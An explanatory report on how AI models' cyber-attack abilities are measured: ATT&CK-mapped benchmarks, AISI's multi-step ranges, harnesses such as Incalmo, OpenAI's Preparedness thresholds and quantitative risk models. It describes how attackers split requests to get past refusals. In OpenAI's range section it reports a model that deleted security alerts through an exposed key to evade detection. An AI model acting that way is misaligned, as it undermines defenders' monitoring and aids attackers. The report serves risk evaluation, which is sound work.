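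Meta's CyberSecEval series includes tests of whether a model complies with requests for help with attacks, sorted by ATT&CK category. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) found that models generally refused the most severe requests. They tested the models' ability to carry out attacks separately.

The tests above concern ordinary computers and office networks. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) instead has 81 tasks involving electrical substations, mapped to MITRE's separate ATT&CK matrix for industrial control systems. The model reads configuration files in 30 tasks, analyses recorded network traffic in another 30, and operates simulated equipment in the other 21, for example by opening a circuit breaker.

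| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CB (2024) | Carry out a technique | 15 tasks | 14, including GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 59% |
| OCCULT (2025) | Answer questions, analyse a directory, act in a simulated network | 46 techniques in one TACTL scenario; 12 directory searches; 60+ simulated actions | DeepSeek-R1, Llama, Mixtral and others | DeepSeek-R1 passed 90% on TACTL |
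| CyberSecEval, ATT&CK requests (2024 edition) | Comply with a request or refuse it | Single prompts, no follow-up | Llama 3 and its competitors | Models generally refused the most severe requests |
| CritBench (2026) | Read files, analyse traffic, operate equipment | 81 tasks | 5, including GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 did best, with 86.4% |

The percentages in the last column aren't comparable, because DeepSeek-R1's 90% is the share of quiz questions it answered correctly, while Claude's 59% is an average success rate over repeated attempts at 15 tasks.

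### Why one score cannot replace another

In CritBench, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 interpreted descriptions of a substation much more reliably than they operated one. When the models worked mainly from an ordinary command line, GPT-5.1 scored 95.7% on the configuration files and 60.1% on the live equipment, while Qwen3.5 scored 80.5% and 25.5%.

Keppler and colleagues then gave the models tools that handle the substation's communication protocols for them. On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 rose to 98.1% and Qwen3.5 to 82.4%. Much of the models' earlier difficulty was therefore in sending correctly formatted instructions, a capability that someone else could supply. A quiz on substation standards would not have shown this gap or how easily better tools could narrow it.

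The live tasks may also be harder for other reasons. Chen and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they score several steps within the same task. GLM-5.2 wrote a valid script or configuration file in 58.6% of the persistence tasks, got the operating system to accept it in 43.3%, and met all the conditions in 31.5%. For every model, the steepest drop came between writing the file and getting the system to accept it. Models can learn what such a file looks like from many examples, but getting it accepted means dealing with the permissions and errors on a particular machine.

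Defensive tests show a similar gap. Black Hat MEA reports that the security software company Simbian tested 11 leading models on hunting for signs of attack. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the evidence for every ATT&CK tactic tested. None passed, although such models give polished explanations of the techniques. Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

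OCCULT classes TACTL as a test of a model used as a "knowledge assistant", where a person asks for advice and does the work. A knowledge score can matter here because a correct explanation may be all the help that attacker needs. The same score doesn't show that the model could do the work alone.

Refusals can also distort results. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly on 3CB, and Anurin and colleagues attribute this to safety filtering that hid what the models could do. Refusals can be difficult to identify, because an automatic count might include apologies, and many of the apologies in the 3CB records were for the model's own incompetence.

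The way refusals are counted can change which harness gives a model the higher score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberPersistBench. The model passed 86 of 203 tasks (42.4%) in the agent harness that Chen and colleagues used for every model. In OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, it passed 81 of 181 (44.8%), after the researchers excluded 22 tasks that the harness's safety policy blocked on all three attempts. Counting those 22 as failures lowers the Codex CLI score to 39.9%, below the score in the common harness.

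The lower count describes what a user of the product as sold would get. The higher count is closer to what the model can do, though only if the blocked tasks were about as difficult as the others. A model that refuses half of its tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest scores 40% on the lower count, the same as a model that refuses nothing and succeeds at 40%. The first model would be far more dangerous if an attacker found a way around its refusals.

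Wan and colleagues avoided this confusion in their test of phishing messages by using versions of Llama 3 without the usual safety training. A model may also attempt an attack that it lacks the ability to complete. In a separate test, Llama 3 405B tried to carry out the phases of a ransomware attack but failed to exploit the target effectively or keep its access.

Their compliance test used individual prompts, with no attempts to trick the model and no follow-up requests. Real attackers disguise their requests, as the GTG-1002 group did when it split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking jobs. A high refusal rate under Lateral Movement means only that a model declines when someone openly asks for help with lateral movement.

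An evaluation can also plan to distinguish what a model knows from what it is willing to do, but use tests that don't separate the two. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) aims to examine how much the model knows about security and how readily it will apply that knowledge to an attack. Its two automated tests are sets of questions and answers and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). A model may fail a CTF because it refused or because it didn't know how to solve it. Solving one shows that the model will help with a puzzle, but not that it would help with an attack.

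### The coverage problem

3CB's fifteen tasks amount to about 2.4% of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques in the version of ATT&CK that Anurin and colleagues used. They still say 3CB is designed to represent "all skills relevant to the cyber offense domain", since it has a challenge for every tactic.

Even that is uncertain. The paper's list of challenges has labels for 13 of the 14 tactics, all except Resource Development. The list places the code-signing challenge under Defense Evasion, but the results give it a technique code that belongs to Resource Development in ATT&CK. Relabelling this one challenge is enough to cover all 14 tactics. Resource Development is also one of the most important tactics for AI misuse, because it includes writing malware.

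A single task per tactic can miss large differences in how well models perform within that tactic. 3CB has one challenge for Persistence, in which the model adds a login key to an account. CyberPersistBench, by Chen and colleagues, has 203 tasks for the same tactic, covering 46 families of mechanism in seven categories. Average success across the models was between 40% and 47.5% in four categories, including system services and user accounts. It was 19.2% for mechanisms triggered by a schedule or event, and 16.3% for those that interfere with how other programs load.

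GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 58.3% of the tasks on system services but only 12.5% of those on one way of interfering with program loading. An evaluator limited to one persistence task could have concluded that the model was fairly good or very poor at persistence, depending on the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that models do better when the system gives immediate feedback, such as an error message, than when they must wait for a scheduled event. If so, test builders who prefer tasks that are quick to run and easy to check may be choosing the tasks that models do best on.

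To estimate a model's success rate on one tactic to within about 10 percentage points, an evaluator would need roughly 96 tasks drawn at random from all the ways of pursuing that tactic. Covering 14 tactics would take about 1,350 tasks, and nobody has a complete list of those ways to draw from.

The usual way of presenting results makes the problem easy to miss. If an evaluator colours in a tactic whenever the model passes a task under it, one pass in each of the 14 tactics fills the whole matrix. Strom and colleagues warned defenders against treating the matrix as a checklist of detected attacks, and the same warning applies to a checklist of AI abilities. An empty cell can understate the model's ability, since it may mean either that the model failed or that nobody ran a test.

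The labels may also suggest that a task tests more than it does. CritBench's mapping includes eight industrial techniques under four tactics. The task mapped to one of them, "Project File Infection", is to audit configuration files, so a model can pass by noticing a suspicious change without showing that it can plant one.

Anurin and colleagues describe their challenges as a sample, call the set version 1.0, and invite others to extend it to all 637 entries, perhaps with several challenges for each. They concede that the sample could be much more representative. It is also not random, because they preferred techniques that were practical to simulate. Adding more challenges chosen in the same way would make the results more precise but would not remove this bias.

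The OCCULT team puts more emphasis on context. Each test must address a specific ability and a specific use of the model, and the questions in a TACTL scenario are linked by a single imagined attack. This makes results easier to interpret, but performance within one scenario in the 2024 presentation was still uneven. The models answered 70% of the questions correctly overall, doing well on questions about scheduled tasks and badly on questions about brute-force password guessing.

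Keppler and colleagues say that their tasks don't represent the full diversity of attacks. Chen and colleagues cover one tactic in depth and don't test the other 13. Testing a single tactic seems the better use of a limited budget when an evaluator already has reason to worry about that tactic, but a poor way to find out which tactic to worry about.

### Weighting by what attackers do

A plain average counts a rare technique as heavily as one that attackers use every day. An evaluator could instead weight each score by how often attackers use the technique or tactic. If pᵢ is the model's success rate on item i and wᵢ is how common that item is, then

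weighted score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The weights could come from Anthropic's mapping of banned accounts to ATT&CK, which linked 84.4% of the accounts to defence evasion, 69% to developing capabilities and 6.5% to lateral movement.

Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of evasion tasks, 80% of capability-development tasks and 10% of lateral-movement tasks. The plain average is 50%, and the weighted score is about 67%. If the next model differs only in succeeding at 90% of the lateral-movement tasks, the plain average rises to about 77%, but the weighted score to only about 70%.

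The second model could be much more dangerous, since an attacker who previously could not get beyond the first machine now might. Few people were using AI for lateral movement, possibly because earlier models were bad at it, so the weighted score barely changes. Weights based on observed AI misuse therefore tend to understate new abilities, but they are suitable for estimating how much a model would help with the misuse that providers already see.

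Basing the weights on all cyberattacks, with or without AI, would avoid this circularity, but most incidents never become public. How often attackers use a technique also doesn't show how important it is, because a technique they rarely need may still determine whether an attack succeeds.

It may be better to use prevalence only to choose techniques within a tactic. An evaluator with room for ten lateral-movement tasks could pick the techniques that attackers use most, then report the result without averaging it with results for other tactics. Accounts of observed attacks are a reasonable basis for that choice, even if they can't reliably show how much lateral movement matters.

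### How current models do

The 3CB and OCCULT scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model on 3CB was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's success rate on 3CB rose by 24.7 percentage points when it had to format its commands in XML instead of JSON, and a score that depends so much on formatting is a poor baseline for measuring progress.

The strongest recent models score close to the maximum on short, isolated tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts its narrow cyber tasks by difficulty and by skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, rather than by ATT&CK tactic. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at almost 100% of the longest tasks in that set, even with a limit on how much text they could process. Evaluators can no longer use tasks this easy to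 tell which of these models is better.

Results on specific techniques are more mixed and depend heavily on the harness. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested models on a practice network built with weaknesses to 14 categories of technique. With a specialised agent harness, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 exploited all 14. Without it, models managed the simpler and better-known attacks but consistently failed at several that required multiple steps. The "100% coverage" refers to these 14 categories, which are unrelated to ATT&CK's 14 tactics.

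The five models Chen and colleagues tested still struggle with persistence, at least when the machine has working defences. In the common harness, the models passed 27.6% to 42.4% of the 203 tasks. On the 128 tasks where the researchers could switch on standard security controls, the models passed 18.8% to 40.6% with the controls off and 5.5% to 13.3% with them on. Models often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and kept repeating it with small changes. Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Mythos, so the strongest models may do better.

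Meta's 2024 finding about human attackers also looks out of date. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3 405B gave people no statistically significant uplift over a search engine in hacking challenges, and an earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, had a similar result. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive abilities much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

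A good score on one tactic is a poor guide to a model's performance in a longer attack. In the common harness, Claude Sonnet 5 beat GLM-5.2 on persistence by 40.4% to 31.5%. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 37 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on an index from the consulting firm Booz Allen that rates models on breaking into a network and taking control of it.

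## Tests that run through a whole attack

A cyber range tests whether an agent can join separate techniques into one attack. The agent has to choose each goal itself, keep what it finds for later use, and notice when an earlier step has gone wrong. In a test of a single technique, the builders choose the goal, and the test ends when the agent reaches it.

The 2017 theft of data from Equifax, an American credit bureau, depended on such links between steps. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers got onto two web servers through a publicly known flaw, found login details on one of them, and used these to take data from 48 databases. A set of CTFs could cover each of those steps, but it would not show whether an agent that found the login details would try them on the databases, or would still have them several hours later.

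Mistakes also have larger consequences in a range than in a CTF, where a wrong guess wastes a few commands. An agent in a range that wrongly concludes it has an administrator's password may base all its later steps on that password.

### AISI's two ranges

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges built for AISI. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a physical plant.

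Both attacks begin after the attacker has got into the network. The chart of results for The Last Ones marks nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In ATT&CK terms, that reconnaissance is Discovery, and the range leaves out most of the work under Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. A takeover that crosses four subnets must depend heavily on Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Most of the 32 steps would fall under the kill chain's seventh stage.

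Folkerts and colleagues also varied how many tokens (fragments of text) a model could process in each attempt. Every tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, and they saw no sign of this levelling off. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The table combines their results with those in AISI's later posts. A dash means the posts give no figure.

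| Model | Average steps of 32, 10M tokens | Average steps of 32, 100M tokens | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | – | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 16 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

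An attacker can buy more tokens without becoming more skilled, but the returns fall quickly. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase in tokens. If that rate continued, it would need around 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost about $30,000 per attempt at AISI's later figure of $85 per 100 million tokens. Using a better model helped far more than adding tokens, since Mythos Preview completed the attack within 100 million.

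AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the April results, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported those for the later version. The rise from 3 to 6 complete runs could be chance, since the 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap (11–60% and 31–83%). The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

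Cooling Tower also shows how a label can mislead. In Folkerts and colleagues' study, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps, and none got past the third. When Mythos Preview failed in April, it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned against concluding that models were bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if some of them get past the point where the others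 stop.

The evidence on newer closed models is more scattered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has results on a different test of whole attacks, CyScenarioBench.

### From complete runs to success at each step

If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, success at one had no effect on the others, and the agent got one try at each, its chance of finishing would be p³², where p is its chance of success at each step. A model that finishes 30% of its runs would then succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that finishes 60% would succeed about 98% of the time. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the share of runs finished.

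The steps are not equally hard, though. In the best run that Folkerts and colleagues recorded, the model completed 22 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. That comes to 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the ten that remained. (AISI's later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours.)

Mythos Preview's April results support the same conclusion. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, and three of them reached 32, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If the model had a 96% chance of completing each step, the failed attempts would have averaged about 12 steps. The model was probably more reliable than 96% early in the attack and less reliable later.

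The steps are also not independent. Good credentials can make several later steps easier, and a false belief about one machine can cause everything the agent tries next to fail. An agent may also fail at the same step in every attempt because it lacks one particular skill, in which case its average chance of success per step would be a poor guide to where the attack stops. Risk models try to account for this dependence by estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

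Agents also retry failed steps. If an agent gets three independent tries at each step, it needs only about a 67% chance of success on each try to complete the step 96% of the time. So a model with a 30% completion rate may make many mistakes and recover from them, which is much easier in a network that nobody is monitoring.

### Why models stall

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI notes that a record of completed steps can't explain such a stall. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to sustain a plan for that long. Two studies help distinguish these explanations by varying how much of the work the model has to do.

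Singer and colleagues first tested several systems in which a language model typed commands directly. They ran these systems on ten simulated networks and compared the results with reference solutions. The best system, which used a prompt written with an expert's help, completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. The systems pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, and used fragile methods to control the machines they had captured. The growing record of their earlier work also hindered them.

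Their alternative, Incalmo, is an agent harness in which the language model chooses the next high-level task, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine. Singer and colleagues based these tasks on kill chain steps. Specialised software agents then carry out each task using methods that human professionals rely on. Other parts of the harness track the network, the possible attack paths and the captured machines for the model.

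Singer and colleagues tested both approaches on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. An attack counted as a success if it obtained at least one critical asset, such as data from an important database. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks, compared with 3 for the best system that typed its own commands. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 each. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, also succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo.

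The models of 2025 could therefore plan a multi-step attack better than their earlier scores suggested, and mostly needed help carrying it out. But Incalmo's agents worked only with known vulnerabilities, and obtaining one asset is easier than taking over a whole network.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that a harness like this hides errors that would stop a model that works alone. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the model, but it matters less for estimating risk, because attackers can build such a harness, as the GTG-1002 group did, or use the one Singer and colleagues have published.

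Mamun and colleagues tested five models on lateral movement in a Windows office network. The agents had to work out the commands and recover from errors themselves, and the researchers varied how much planning help they received. There were two scenarios. In the simpler one, the agent disables security monitoring, obtains an administrator's credentials, uses them to reach a protected file on another machine, and cleans up. The harder one requires several moves between machines.

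In one mode, a human expert supplied a list of 9 or 10 tasks with a check for each. In another, the model had background information and wrote its own plan. In the fully autonomous mode, it had only the objective and whatever it could learn from the first machine. The table shows the most tasks any model completed.

| Source of the plan | Simpler scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 9 of 9, by three models | 6 of 10, by two models |
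| Model, with background information | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Model, fully autonomous | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because without the expert's list each model was scored against tasks it had set itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 autonomous tasks, but the four it missed included final access to the target. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials but found another route to the protected file and read it. An evaluator who checked only the planned route would have missed that success.

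Many of the failures involved credentials. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 searched for credentials for 29 minutes and found none. It then carried on as though it had the access it needed, reusing an old administrator password that did not work on the new machine, and did not reach its objective. Evaluators can see this kind of error on a range but not in a test of Credential Access alone, because the agent made it after the search had failed.

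Even with an expert's plan, no model completed more than 6 of the 10 tasks in the harder scenario. This is consistent with Singer and colleagues' view that execution was a serious weakness, although the plan clearly helped in the simpler scenario. The scores are the best of multiple runs, so they overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. However, the models might have gone further with more tokens, since the longest run used about 1.25 million, compared with the 100 million that AISI allowed.

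The judge in each run was another instance of the model under test, so it could mistake partial results for success, as the agents themselves did. Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict by hand, but only for the runs with an expert's plan.

### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark of the same name, with tests built from real incidents. The researchers turn each incident into an attack tree, a diagram of the routes an attacker could take and the conditions each requires, then build a new environment around it. Some tests cover a single task, some cover one route through the tree, and others cover a full campaign with several possible routes.

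Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be fooled, or recordings of meetings in which somebody mentions login details. The agent may have to keep up a false identity over several exchanges and change its approach if an employee becomes suspicious. 3CB mostly left out this human side of an attack. Some environments also have monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Irregular concedes that no simulation can fully reproduce a real organisation's defences and people, and that its methods for tracking how errors build up are still coarse.

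The table compares results on whole scenarios with results on Irregular's single-task challenges. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), and the others come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Network attack tasks | Vulnerability tasks | Evasion tasks | Whole scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None solved |
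| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in most attempts at network attack tasks but couldn't complete a scenario. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, found that the model usually had the individual techniques but was unreliable at ordering and adapting them over a long attack. The evaluation attributes more of the failure to planning than the other two studies do, but the tests differ. Incalmo's networks had no employees who might become suspicious, and its harness kept track of much of the information for the model.

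By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, but its evasion score was almost the same as the two older models'. (The set of single tasks may have changed since GPT-5.3-Codex, so small differences in those columns mean little.) Models seem to have become much better at completing attacks without becoming better at hiding them. Either most of the scenarios don't require much hiding, or the basic evasion models could already do was enough.

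### RAND's comparison with people

Range scores alone do not measure uplift. The recent RAND report by Sperisen and colleagues comes closer to measuring it by comparing agents with people, although it used CTFs rather than a range. In RAND's earlier study, participants had chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025 and up to eight hours per attempt, but even those with some background in cybersecurity almost never solved the harder challenges.

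Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the human operators did little except deal with frozen processes.

These results are strong evidence that agents made these particular puzzles much easier, but weaker evidence about novices attacking real networks. No group of novices used the agents under the same conditions as the earlier participants. One model also benefited from progress another had left on the target, so some times and costs may be lower than they would have been from a clean start. Sperisen and colleagues treat this partly as a finding, since an agent might exploit a system that an earlier intruder had left half-repaired.

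### Networks without defenders

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had access. It did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice the attacker and remove it, a model that otherwise finished 60% of its runs would finish about 12%.

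The chance of detection also depends on how noisily the agent works. An agent that needs nine tries to complete a step gives a defender nine opportunities to notice it. A range that counts only completed steps gives this agent the same score as one that succeeds quietly on its first try. Giving an agent more tokens may even widen the gap between its range score and how well it would do in a real attack, if it uses them to make more attempts.

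Ranges also guarantee a working attack path, because their builders plant a chain of weaknesses and check that it works. A real company's network may have no such chain, or the agent may spend days on a weakness that leads nowhere. OpenAI adds that its own simulated networks contain fewer irrelevant details than a network people have worked in for years, which makes the right path easier to find.

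AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues also call for active defenders, but point out that such tests are complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Evaluators would therefore have to specify the defence as carefully as the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to specify the attacker.

### End-to-end attacks in OpenAI's thresholds

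OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, refers to whole attacks in both of its upper cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding flaws that matter in real operations and making use of them.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model whose cyber abilities OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI had analyzed past incidents and found that severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill. The test for whole attacks was its Cyber Range, which has 15 scenarios in simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex.

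The table groups the scenarios by ATT&CK tactic, based on MITRE's pre-2026 definitions and OpenAI's short descriptions of the scenarios. Many scenarios involve several tactics, so they appear in more than one row.

| Tactic | Scenarios that involve it | Passed by GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral Movement | 12 | 10 |
| Credential Access | 6 | 4 |
| Privilege Escalation | 5 | 4 |
| Collection | 3 | 2 |
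| Command and Control | 2 | 2 |
| Defense Evasion | 2 | 1 |

Lateral Movement is the most common tactic in the set, and no description mentions Impact. Failures are also hard to trace to one tactic. A scenario called Leaked Token counts as a failure in each of the first four rows of the table, although a single difficult step may have stopped the model. The model failed only two other scenarios, one about avoiding security software and one about intercepting network traffic.

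OpenAI set a generous pass mark of one success in 16 attempts. Google DeepMind's tests of later Gemini models also required only one success. OpenAI did reject some unintended solutions. In the scenario about avoiding security software, the model set off too many alerts, then found an exposed key to the alert system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI closed that gap, and the model then failed. OpenAI was right to fix the test, but a real attacker would have used the shortcut, so the later failure is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

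GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet OpenAI's marks on all three tests. OpenAI regards this as necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated targets were not hardened. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold and applied the label as a precaution. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the same model also calls the High label conservative and contrasts it with the model's failure to complete any CyScenarioBench scenario.

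The same model passed 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's test of whole attacks but solved none in the other test. Several of OpenAI's scenarios seem to involve only two or three main steps, which may explain much of the difference. The precaution still seems reasonable, because GPT-6 Astra was completing most of its CyScenarioBench attempts seven months later.

Astra became OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model can reach that level in either of two ways. It can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. Or it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

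OpenAI's summary of why Astra is Critical matches the first condition. The automated tests in its assessment mostly measure whether a model can find flaws, analyse software or build exploits, and its own experts tested Astra against hardened browsers and operating systems. CyScenarioBench provides some support for the second condition, but Irregular also reports that Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Because either condition is enough, a model can be Critical before anyone has shown that it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

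## Estimating attack risk from success at each tactic

A model's score on a cyber range shows what the model can do, but not how much harm attackers will cause with it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that evaluators often confuse the two. To assess a risk, an evaluator must know what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how bad it would be. Capability tests mostly address what could go wrong. They also give some idea of how often, since attackers prefer tools that work, but attackers also care about cost, the number of victims they can reach, the skill a tool demands and the chance of evading defences. How bad the harm is depends on who uses the tool and for what purpose.

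Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing. Language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's programme of free domain names. If losing free domain names reduced phishing that much, writing the emails was probably not what had limited attacks.

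This evidence is only suggestive. Counts of reported attacks don't measure whether attacks became more convincing or profitable, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Their more general point still holds, because a test of email writing cannot detect a shortage of domain names among attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also applied their approach to chatbots used as hacking assistants. The models usually agreed to help and were moderately accurate, and they judged the risk to be moderate. This is a reasoned opinion, and another expert could reach a different one without either being able to say exactly where they disagreed. Swanda later co-authored a project that tried to quantify such judgements.

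### Nine scenarios and four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. For each kind of attack, the calculation is

yearly risk = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per successful attack

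An "actor" is a person or group that carries out this kind of attack, and harm is measured as economic damage in dollars. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in risk. If AI raised each factor by 25%, the risk would rise to about 2.4 times its original level.

Murray and colleagues started from Google DeepMind's seven archetypes but found them too narrow, because some, such as phishing, cover only one step of an attack. Their own scenarios each specify an attacker, a target and a route. The last column of the table shows how the estimated risk changed when attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

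| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing followed by invoice fraud | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| Stealing logins by phishing and selling them | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| Denial of service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Higher |
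| Ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses | About ten people with about $1 million | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | About ten people with about $1 million | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | A leading cyber-capable institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | A leading cyber-capable institution | Higher |
| Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Lower |

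The risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the results don't show what share of all cybercrime AI makes worse, and the two falls are more surprising than the seven rises.

### Which tactics count

Murray and colleagues divide each attack into ATT&CK tactics to estimate its chance of success. They considered attack trees like those behind Irregular's scenarios, but these would have required treating one network as typical of thousands, finding data about that exact setup, and asking experts for a possibly unmanageable number of probabilities. They preferred ATT&CK to the kill chain because its longer list of tactics can describe both an amateur's short attack and a state's long one. The kill chain would have required a single probability for everything under "actions on objectives".

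They include a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack. In the scenario about ransomware against smaller businesses, they leave out Persistence because the attackers may finish before they need it. In one analysis they cite, the average time to a ransom demand was around 17 hours. They leave out Credential Access because it overlaps with Privilege Escalation. They also leave out Defense Evasion because hiding well improves the chances of success at nearly every other tactic, and they already count that effect in their estimates for those tactics.

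The model sets the probability of success at Reconnaissance and Resource Development to 100%, because an attacker who fails to prepare never launches the attack. Such failures instead reduce the number of attempts in the model, and better preparation raises the chances of success at later tactics.

The ransomware model fixes the success rate for preparation at 100% and has no separate estimate for concealment. These choices avoid double counting, but they mean the model can't show AI helping with either tactic. This makes its results hard to compare with evidence about where attackers use AI, such as Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which found misuse concentrated in preparation and concealment.

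The choices also partly explain why SaferAI's estimates contrast with Google DeepMind's survey, in which weaponization and reconnaissance were the most expensive stages. SaferAI fixes the probability of success at 100% for the two nearest ATT&CK tactics. Both can be right, because preparation can take months and still almost always succeed.

### Multiplying the chances

If an attack requires tactics T₁ to Tₙ, its overall chance of success is

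P(success) = P(T₁) × P(T₂ given T₁) × … × P(Tₙ given T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

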